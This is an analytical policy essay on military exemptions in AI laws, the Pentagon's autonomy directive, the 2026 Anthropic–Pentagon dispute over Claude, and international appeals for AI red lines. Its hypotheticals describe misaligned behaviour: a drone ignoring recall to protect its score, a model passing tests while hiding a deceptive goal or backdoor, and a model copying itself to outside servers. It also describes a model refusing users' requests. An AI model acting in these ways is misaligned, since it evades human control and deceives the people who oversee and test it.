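These rules deal better with an inaccurate weapon than with a misaligned one. Suppose the drone ignores a recall order because its model has learned that returning early lowers its score. SB 53 refers to a model that evades its user's control, which is almost exactly this failure, but it exempts lawful federal operations. The AI Act excludes the army's use. The GGE's draft no longer includes the clause on weapons that change their own mission. No AI-specific law would require the army to look for the fault before launch, although the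 army might do so for its own reasons.

The drone could also lose its exemption. If the police later borrowed it to patrol a border, its use would no longer be exclusively military, and the AI Act could apply.

### Legal powers, secrecy and the arms race

European lawmakers had little choice about some of these exemptions. The EU treaty leaves national security to member states, and the Commission attributes the convention's defence clause to the Statute that founded the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2024) confirms in its explanatory report that the convention's purpose is limited to the organisation's mandate. To cover military uses, governments would have had to change the organisation's powers or negotiate the treaty elsewhere.

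The same reason cannot explain the limit on the UN panel, because the General Assembly may discuss military AI and voted on two resolutions about it a few months after creating the panel. The reason also does not fully explain California's exemption. A state cannot tell the federal armed forces how to fight, but SB 53 imposes duties on companies. The legislature could have tried to require companies to assess the risks of their military contracts, though the federal government might have challenged such a rule in court.

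The need for secrecy is another reason to leave out military uses. The UN panel recruits its members through an open call and summarises existing research, which would not give it access to classified tests. Even the countries that signed the REAIM declaration agreed to share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security". An army that published the weaknesses of its targeting software would help its enemies exploit them. This justifies keeping test results secret, but not going without tests. A government can appoint inspectors with security clearance, as many do for nuclear weapons.

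Critics object that the exemptions leave out the actors most likely to race each other, a point Aguirre made about bodies such as the OECD. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, felt pressure to keep up with rivals even though his country started the summits. In comments at the A Coruña summit, which Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* took from Reuters, he said that Russia and China were "moving very fast". He thought this made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

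The objection is stronger for weapons than for misalignment. Private companies build the leading general-purpose models, and they compete for customers as well as for military contracts. The AI Act and SB 53 cover much of that commercial competition. An exemption for armies would leave a bigger gap if governments started training the most capable models themselves, or if a company developed its best model only for a defence ministry.

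### Whether the exemptions made agreement possible

Lawmakers might also exempt defence because they could not otherwise agree. The drafting records give this explanation some support, though how much varies by text.

The best evidence concerns the Council of Europe's national security clause. A report by GPPi, a Berlin think tank, lists the exemptions for national security and the private sector among the key compromises of the negotiations, which the European Commission and the United States dominated. Eleven non-member states took part, including Israel and Japan, so the drafters had to satisfy governments with large security services. Campaigners asked the drafters to "reject blanket exemptions" in an open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve-outs*, without success. The defence clause, by contrast, follows from the organisation's Statute, so nobody needed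 to bargain for it.

In the EU, the Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, already excluded AI systems built or used exclusively for military purposes. Governments and the European Parliament then argued about how far the exemption should reach. Slovenia, which chaired the governments' talks in late 2021, put forward a compromise text. ECNL (2022) complained that this text left unclear whether the exemption would cover a company that developed military AI on its own initiative, without a government contract, and whether it would cover activities that do not involve lethal force, such as peacekeeping.

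The final text of the AI Act exempts AI used for any defence purpose, by any type of organisation. Negotiators settled the exemption in the last stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. A commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* lists the Act's scope among several points on which they disagreed. This is consistent with a bargain over national security, but it does not suggest that anyone seriously tried to regulate weapons and gave up to save the Act.

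For the UN panel, successive drafts show the exemption appearing and then becoming stricter:

| Draft (2025) | What it says about military AI |
|---|---|
| Starting paper, 28 February | Nothing |
| Zero draft, March | Nothing in the operative paragraphs |
| Second revision, June | Describes an earlier UN agreement as covering "the non-military domain" |
| Third revision | The resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI |
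| Fourth revision, 17 July | The resolution, the panel and the Dialogue are all "limited to" the non-military domain |
| Final text, 26 August | The same as the fourth revision |

The drafting began with the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reproduces the zero draft's operative paragraphs in its comments (ICC, 2025). The limit to non-military uses first appears in the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). That revision uses the limit only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to create the panel. The third revision applies the limit to the new resolution, and the fourth extends it to everything the panel does.

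These drafts do not show who asked for the change or why. Some states may have made it a condition of their support, or they may only have wanted to keep the panel within the terms of the earlier agreement. According to Global Partners Digital, China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, could not support the text in June for reasons unrelated to weapons. They wanted more help for developing countries and a stronger role for governments.

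After the fourth revision, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors who led the talks, sent a letter giving states until 1 p.m. the next day to object (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). States changed other parts of the text before adopting it in August, including dropping a plan to negotiate a declaration on AI governance and limiting the number of panel members from one country. They left the military clause unchanged, so they evidently regarded it as settled, whether or not any of them had insisted on it.

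The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, while it voted on both military resolutions in December. This suggests that leaving out defence made agreement easier, at least at first. But in early 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's powers, according to The Republic. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with Russia and China in favour.

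By November 2026, UN members were divided even over civilian AI. A committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly begun. Russia backs UN work on civilian AI and votes against resolutions on military AI, which fits the idea that excluding military uses secured its support. The United States now opposes both, so its record does not fit that idea.

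The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists California's exemption alongside other amendments that narrowed definitions, reduced reporting duties for smaller developers and limited some categories of safety incident to cases of actual harm. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, so the new bill's supporters had good reason to remove anything that might lead him to veto it too. The list does not show which amendment mattered most, but the reduced duties for developers probably mattered more to the companies lobbying on the bill than the exemption for the federal government did.

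## The Pentagon's autonomy rules and its dispute with Anthropic

Civilian AI laws exempt most of what the American armed forces do, so the main rules on American autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own. Its directive on autonomy requires testing and approval by senior officials, but the Pentagon can waive or rewrite it. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to keep a further limit in its contracts by refusing to let the military use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare. One of its reasons was that current models are too unreliable, which is partly a concern about misalignment. But the two sides mainly disagreed about who should decide how the military uses AI, so a clearer distinction between autonomous weapons and misalignment would probably not have prevented the dispute.

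### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it.

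A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. As in the GGE's final report, the operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. The weapon's software may still find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot.

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander could presumably exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

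The rules on testing and design are more specific:

- The armed forces must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
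- After later changes to the software, testers must check that the safety features still work.

The Pentagon therefore already holds itself to a version of the reliability rule that American diplomats reportedly helped delete in Geneva. The Pentagon's version also covers misalignment, though not as a separate problem, because it counts any inability of a weapon to perform "as intended or designed" as a failure. A drone that had learned the wrong goal would fail by this definition, but tests might not reveal the failure if the drone behaved well only during them.

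Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the forces start using it. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve its development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve its use. The officials check the arrangements for human judgement, the tests and the legal review. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

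Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do supervised defences that shoot down incoming attacks on bases, ships or drones, or systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the process is. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the risks and noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have had a senior review. Perhaps none had needed one, or the Pentagon had not disclosed any that took place. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to guide weapons programmes, but no major new limits.

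The directive does not apply to cyber operations, mines or software that is not part of a weapon. An AI model that summarises intelligence reports at a headquarters therefore falls outside it, even if an officer uses the summary to choose a target.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judges in one of the later lawsuits wrote that the Pentagon had used it in connection with various military operations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The fullest public account of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out undisputed facts and quotes both sides' emails. The order calls the Pentagon the Department of War, the name the administration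 now uses.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, who could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It kept contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model the Pentagon was already running.

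In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Over the winter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In that post, Michael is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development.

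Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since invoking the act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

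Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The sanctions followed quickly:

1. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military and others to phase it out.
2. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
3. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
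4. Within days, the department's chief information officer told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department was still negotiating with Anthropic just after formally designating the company a danger. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Unreliability, principle and law

Anthropic gave three kinds of reason for keeping the prohibitions, and they apply differently to weapons and surveillance.

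Anthropic's main argument about weapons, as Amodei told the department, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In its February statement, Anthropic added that fully autonomous weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today". It said it had offered to work with the department on research to make such weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. This objection could lapse as the technology improves.

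Anthropic also objected on principle. In a January 2026 essay that discussed both surveillance and autonomous weapons, Amodei wrote that democracies need firm limits on AI to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". In court, the company argued that dropping the restrictions would contradict its values and founding purpose. The danger here is that a government could use AI to dominate people, and a more obedient model would make that easier.

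The legal argument was about surveillance. Anthropic believed that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about a person and have a model combine them into a detailed profile. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent this, so it would not meet Anthropic's objection.

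| Reason | Where it mainly applies | Whether a reliable, fully aligned model would remove the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Autonomous weapons | Yes, if tests could establish that it was reliable |
| Principle | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | No |
| Gaps in the law | Surveillance | No, but new legislation might |

Only unreliability concerns misalignment, and only in part. A model can attack the wrong vehicle because the picture is blurred, which is a lack of ability, or because it was trained to favour decisive answers over accurate ones, which is misalignment. Anthropic's objection covered both. In a declaration that the court treated as undisputed, the company said that large language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when the models act with little supervision.

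Misalignment also played a small part in the surveillance argument, because Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But most critics of mass surveillance would object just as much to a system that collected exactly what its user wanted.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to care about its reputation for safety, so its stated motives may not have been its only ones. But the restrictions also risked losing it a large customer. The company told the court that the sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

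### The government's reply

The government mainly argued that the state, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses of AI are acceptable. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, the commander-in-chief is accountable to voters, who cannot remove a technology executive, and the armed forces already have to obey the law. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

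The department also had a practical worry. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander under attack could not wait for such a call. Even if no call were required, people might disagree about what the contract covered. For example, a ship's missile defence in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, but some people would not call shooting down a missile "lethal autonomous warfare".

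Anthropic replied in March that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought operational control beyond those two restrictions. This finding does not make the department's worry unreasonable, but clearer definitions could have addressed much of it.

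The weak point in the government's argument is that "lawful" rules out little. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can change by itself. If the department abolished senior review, a weapon that had not received it could still be lawful. An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore not guarantee even the protections the Pentagon now requires.

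Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, an American radio station. He also said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in it. His statement about weapons would still allow a munition that picks its own target after launch, because the commander who launches it is involved.

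### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different statutes. One suit, in the Northern District of California, also challenged the orders from Trump and Hegseth. Anthropic filed the other directly with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
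| Main statute | A procurement law on sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Spring 2026 | Blocked the sanctions on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin wrote in March that her order did not require the department to use Anthropic's products and that it could still choose another supplier (Lin, 2026). Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

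In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company due process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns covert sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and the government could give no concrete reason to expect sabotage. The government had first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version.

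The appeals court gave the department much more leeway. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk covered by the 2018 act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

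On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain, though the California ruling went against the wider sanctions. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is safe enough to run a weapon.

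### The memorandum of June 2026

While both cases were in progress, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June. It orders agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models faster and from several suppliers. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, reported that many people saw the rule on ending contracts as a response to the Anthropic case.

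The memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and take account of rapid progress in AI. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without releasing it.

The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", which could lead to a shorter or narrower senior review. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. AI safety researchers would call these alignment and control. The memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research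 on both and to develop standard methods for testing AI.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. The functional definition already works well for new technology, so it would be more useful to explain how the testing rules apply to a general-purpose model that the Pentagon buys from a company and replaces every few months. Treating each new version as different enough to need another senior review would be slow, but skipping the review might let new faults through.

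### Rival suppliers and Google's old pledge

Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but not other companies' AI. Hegseth told the company in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the sanctions, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater" in a message to staff that later leaked. He apologised for the message a few days later in a statement in which Anthropic also said that OpenAI itself had since called the deal confusing.

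A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the sanctions would discourage experts from discussing catastrophic misuse of AI. But their employers' willingness to sell to the department probably mattered more to the outcome, because it made Claude easier to replace.

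Google published principles in 2018 that ruled out developing AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed that pledge in February 2025, which it could do alone, just as the Pentagon can revise its own directive. Anthropic's restriction was much narrower, since it allowed most other military uses, but it was part of a contract, so the customer had to accept it.

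### The new command and the money behind it

The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more autonomous systems. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered a new manager position for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, reporting directly to senior leaders, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve the military's drone operations, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). An internal memo of 30 November set deadlines for establishing the command, with the goal that it begin work by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

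The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026. Public bodies that study AI safety have received far less. The request was roughly a hundred times the £100 million in initial funding that Britain gave in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and more than a thousand times the $10 million maximum that Congress allowed the American institute for 2024.

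The comparison shows the difference in scale but exaggerates the difference in concern for safety. The Pentagon's money pays for aircraft, boats and their software, which cost much more than researchers and computers, and some of it pays for the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires. The figures also cover different years. It would be better to compare what the Pentagon spends on autonomous systems with what it spends on testing them, but those amounts are hard to work out from the request. The June memorandum orders research on AI controllability, but only as far as Congress funds it.

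### When a model's weaknesses become a weapon's

The dispute is hard to classify because Claude is not a weapon but could become part of one. Language models sometimes fill gaps in the evidence with plausible guesses. In an office report, Claude might invent a reference, which a careful reader would catch. If an officer used Claude to rank targets, it might describe a lorry as a rocket launcher because launchers had been in the area the day before. The officer could check the pictures but might not have time. If Claude selected the targets itself, the same guess could lead directly to an attack.

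The weakness is the same in all three cases, but the Pentagon's rules on it are not:

| Claude's role | Status under Directive 3000.09 | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports at a headquarters | Not a weapon | Nothing |
| Ranking targets inside a weapon system, with an operator choosing | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Testing, but no senior review |
| Selecting and attacking targets | Part of an autonomous weapon | Testing and, in most cases, senior review |

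Responsibility for finding the weakness is also divided. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude but cannot see what the military asks it to do. The department and its contractors know the setting and test each new version before using it, but they did not train it. Both could miss a fault that appears only in combat. Developers and armies therefore have a good reason to share test results, which is close to what Anthropic proposed when it offered joint research.

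Both sides cited the model's unpredictability to support their positions. Anthropic argued that nobody should yet trust Claude to choose whom to kill. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that the department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

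These statements describe a real problem, but they give little reason to exclude only Anthropic. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so if unpredictability were enough to bar a supplier, the department would have to bar Anthropic's competitors too. The difference was that the department distrusted Anthropic, which is a judgement about the company's people rather than its software.

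The sabotage the government fears would resemble misalignment in its effects. A model poisoned by a hostile developer and a model that accidentally learned a deceptive goal could both pass every test and then misbehave in the field. Changing suppliers helps against a saboteur but may not help against misalignment, because the new supplier's model may also have learned the wrong goal. Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden faults. Research on deceptive alignment offers a possible explanation, but it applies to every company's models.

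Michael also warned in the memorandum of "drift", saying that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic answered that a deployed model is static, and that it has to train a complete replacement to change anything. This rules out Claude gradually changing by itself while the department uses it, but even a static model can lose accuracy when conditions change.

The usual definition of misalignment, behaviour that developers and users did not intend, fits this case poorly because the developer and the user wanted different things. If Claude refused to select a target because Anthropic had trained it not to, Anthropic would consider the refusal correct, while a commander would consider it a dangerous failure. A milder case had already occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,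 and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. For military systems, the June memorandum settles such disagreements in the government's favour by barring suppliers from changing the systems' behaviour without approval.

Separating the issues might have made the negotiation over weapons easier. The parties could have treated weapons as a question of reliability and agreed on tests that Claude would have to pass before anyone used it to select targets. Directive 3000.09 already provides much of the framework. This would have addressed Anthropic's main objection about weapons without requiring the department to accept a permanent ban. The parties would still have disagreed about surveillance, which no test of the model could settle, and about the department's demand that suppliers accept every lawful use. Lin's finding that the sanctions punished public criticism is another reason to doubt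 that separating the issues would have prevented them.

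## International appeals that list both risks together

International appeals often put autonomous weapons, loss of control and other dangers in a single list or speech. Their scope is far broader than that of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which concerned two named uses of one model. These appeals attract many supporters but have produced less than the narrower campaign for a weapons treaty, which has missed its own deadline. Many of the appeals rely on the phrase "human control", which lets governments agree without settling which risk they mean.

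### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's 80th session. Its signatories asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line is a ban on something an AI system does or on something people do with one.

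About 200 people signed at first, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. By mid-2026 the campaign counted more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations as signatories. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, and a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did senior staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese AI company Z.ai and several professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing also signed. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons, signed as individuals. Stop Killer Robots was not among the organisations that signed.

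The campaigners gave ten examples of possible red lines, in two groups:

- **Uses of AI:** handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonating humans, harming children, and manipulating whole populations with superhuman persuasion.
- **Behaviour of AI systems:** large-scale cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication without permission, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

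This division resembles the one between misuse and misalignment that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser, helped draw in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. It isn't entirely consistent. A terrorist who asks a model to help design a pathogen is misusing the model, but the campaigners classify this as behaviour.

The weapons example covers systems "used for killing a human" without meaningful human control and accountability. A munition that attacks only radars might therefore fall outside it, although the Geneva definition includes such a munition. But if the munition had a self-destruct timer and no radio link, it could fall under the shutdown example, because nobody could stop it immediately. Anyone drafting a real agreement would have to decide whether a rule written for runaway software should also apply to munitions.

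The campaigners left such questions to scientists and diplomats, saying they do "not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Pachocki's signature therefore does not commit him to a ban on autonomous weapons or any other item on the list.

They also suggested a timetable. States could endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and discuss them at the UN's AI dialogue in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would start them. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have been starting negotiations by the end of 2026, when the signatories wanted an enforceable agreement.

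The campaigners say they dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. They also say the same six risks, including loss of control and autonomous weapons, came up "independently" every time. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the organisers had already published examples and the participants presumably knew them. In late November 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still asking states for a framework on AI risks, so the campaign's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

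### What Washington and Beijing mean by human control

The campaigners cite the United States and China as evidence that rivals can agree on red lines. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. The readout covers AI safety and military AI in separate, much vaguer sentences. On military AI, the leaders stressed only that countries should consider the risks and develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner".

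The campaign says the two countries' shared principle also forbids delegating "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, but the leaders mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that wording, software could still detect a missile, judge whether the attack is real and recommend a response. Researchers who study nuclear escalation worry most about uses like these.

The agreement did not require either government to give anything up. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it did not arise from fear that either country was about to let AI control its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called the principle "a good place to start". An expert interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) had predicted that "even the craziest dictator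 can probably agree" on it. Sullivan nevertheless presented the agreement as an important step on "AI safety and risk", according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

The next steps were slow. President Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) separately lists a planned memorandum on military crisis communication. It is unclear which incidents the new AI channel is for (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If a drone misidentified a ship and attacked it, officials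 might not know which arrangement to use.

The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still calls it AI. As the White House uses it, the term covers all AI, including the image classifier on a small drone.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This official Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

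The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a military agreement. He told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Eight days later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

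Bessent's sentence contains two standards. "Any military decisions" would include a single drone strike, while "major military actions" probably would not. "Involved" is a weak condition, since launching the drone might satisfy it. China's standard for control may also be weak, since its narrow definition of autonomous weapons suggests that an off switch might be enough.

The table applies the three statements to a weapon, a misaligned model and a case that is neither.

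| Statement | Drone that selects and attacks a vehicle | Office model that copies itself to outside servers | Software that gives a false missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered if a person makes the final decision |
| Xi, November 2026 | Unclear | Covered | Unclear |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Depends on what "involved" and "major" mean | Not covered | Allowed if a person takes part in the response |

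Xi's wording fits misalignment best because he connected human control with safety risks, while Bessent's fits weapons. Both governments can therefore support human control without having agreed on a rule for either risk. They may have left the wording open so that talks could continue, but an army could not use it to decide whether a particular weapon is acceptable.

### The Secretary-General's two deadlines

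In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. On 25 August 2026 the two organisations repeated their appeal for bans and restrictions, warning that "the risks have intensified" (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). In November the parties to the CCW gave the Geneva talks two more years, so states will miss the deadline.

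Two days after that decision, Guterres set another deadline, for AI in general. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He also wanted them to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

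Guterres mentioned both risks on both days. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in Barbados he also called for action against "killer robots". The next day he told the Security Council that states need common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks. In the same speech he repeated his call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But he asked for separate agreements on the two risks, so he distinguished them more than the Red Lines list does.

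At these events, "human control" could refer to control over weapons or over AI models. Guterres told the Security Council that humans must keep control over "life-and-death decisions", by which he meant the use of force. The day before, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, had said that summit participants wanted an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

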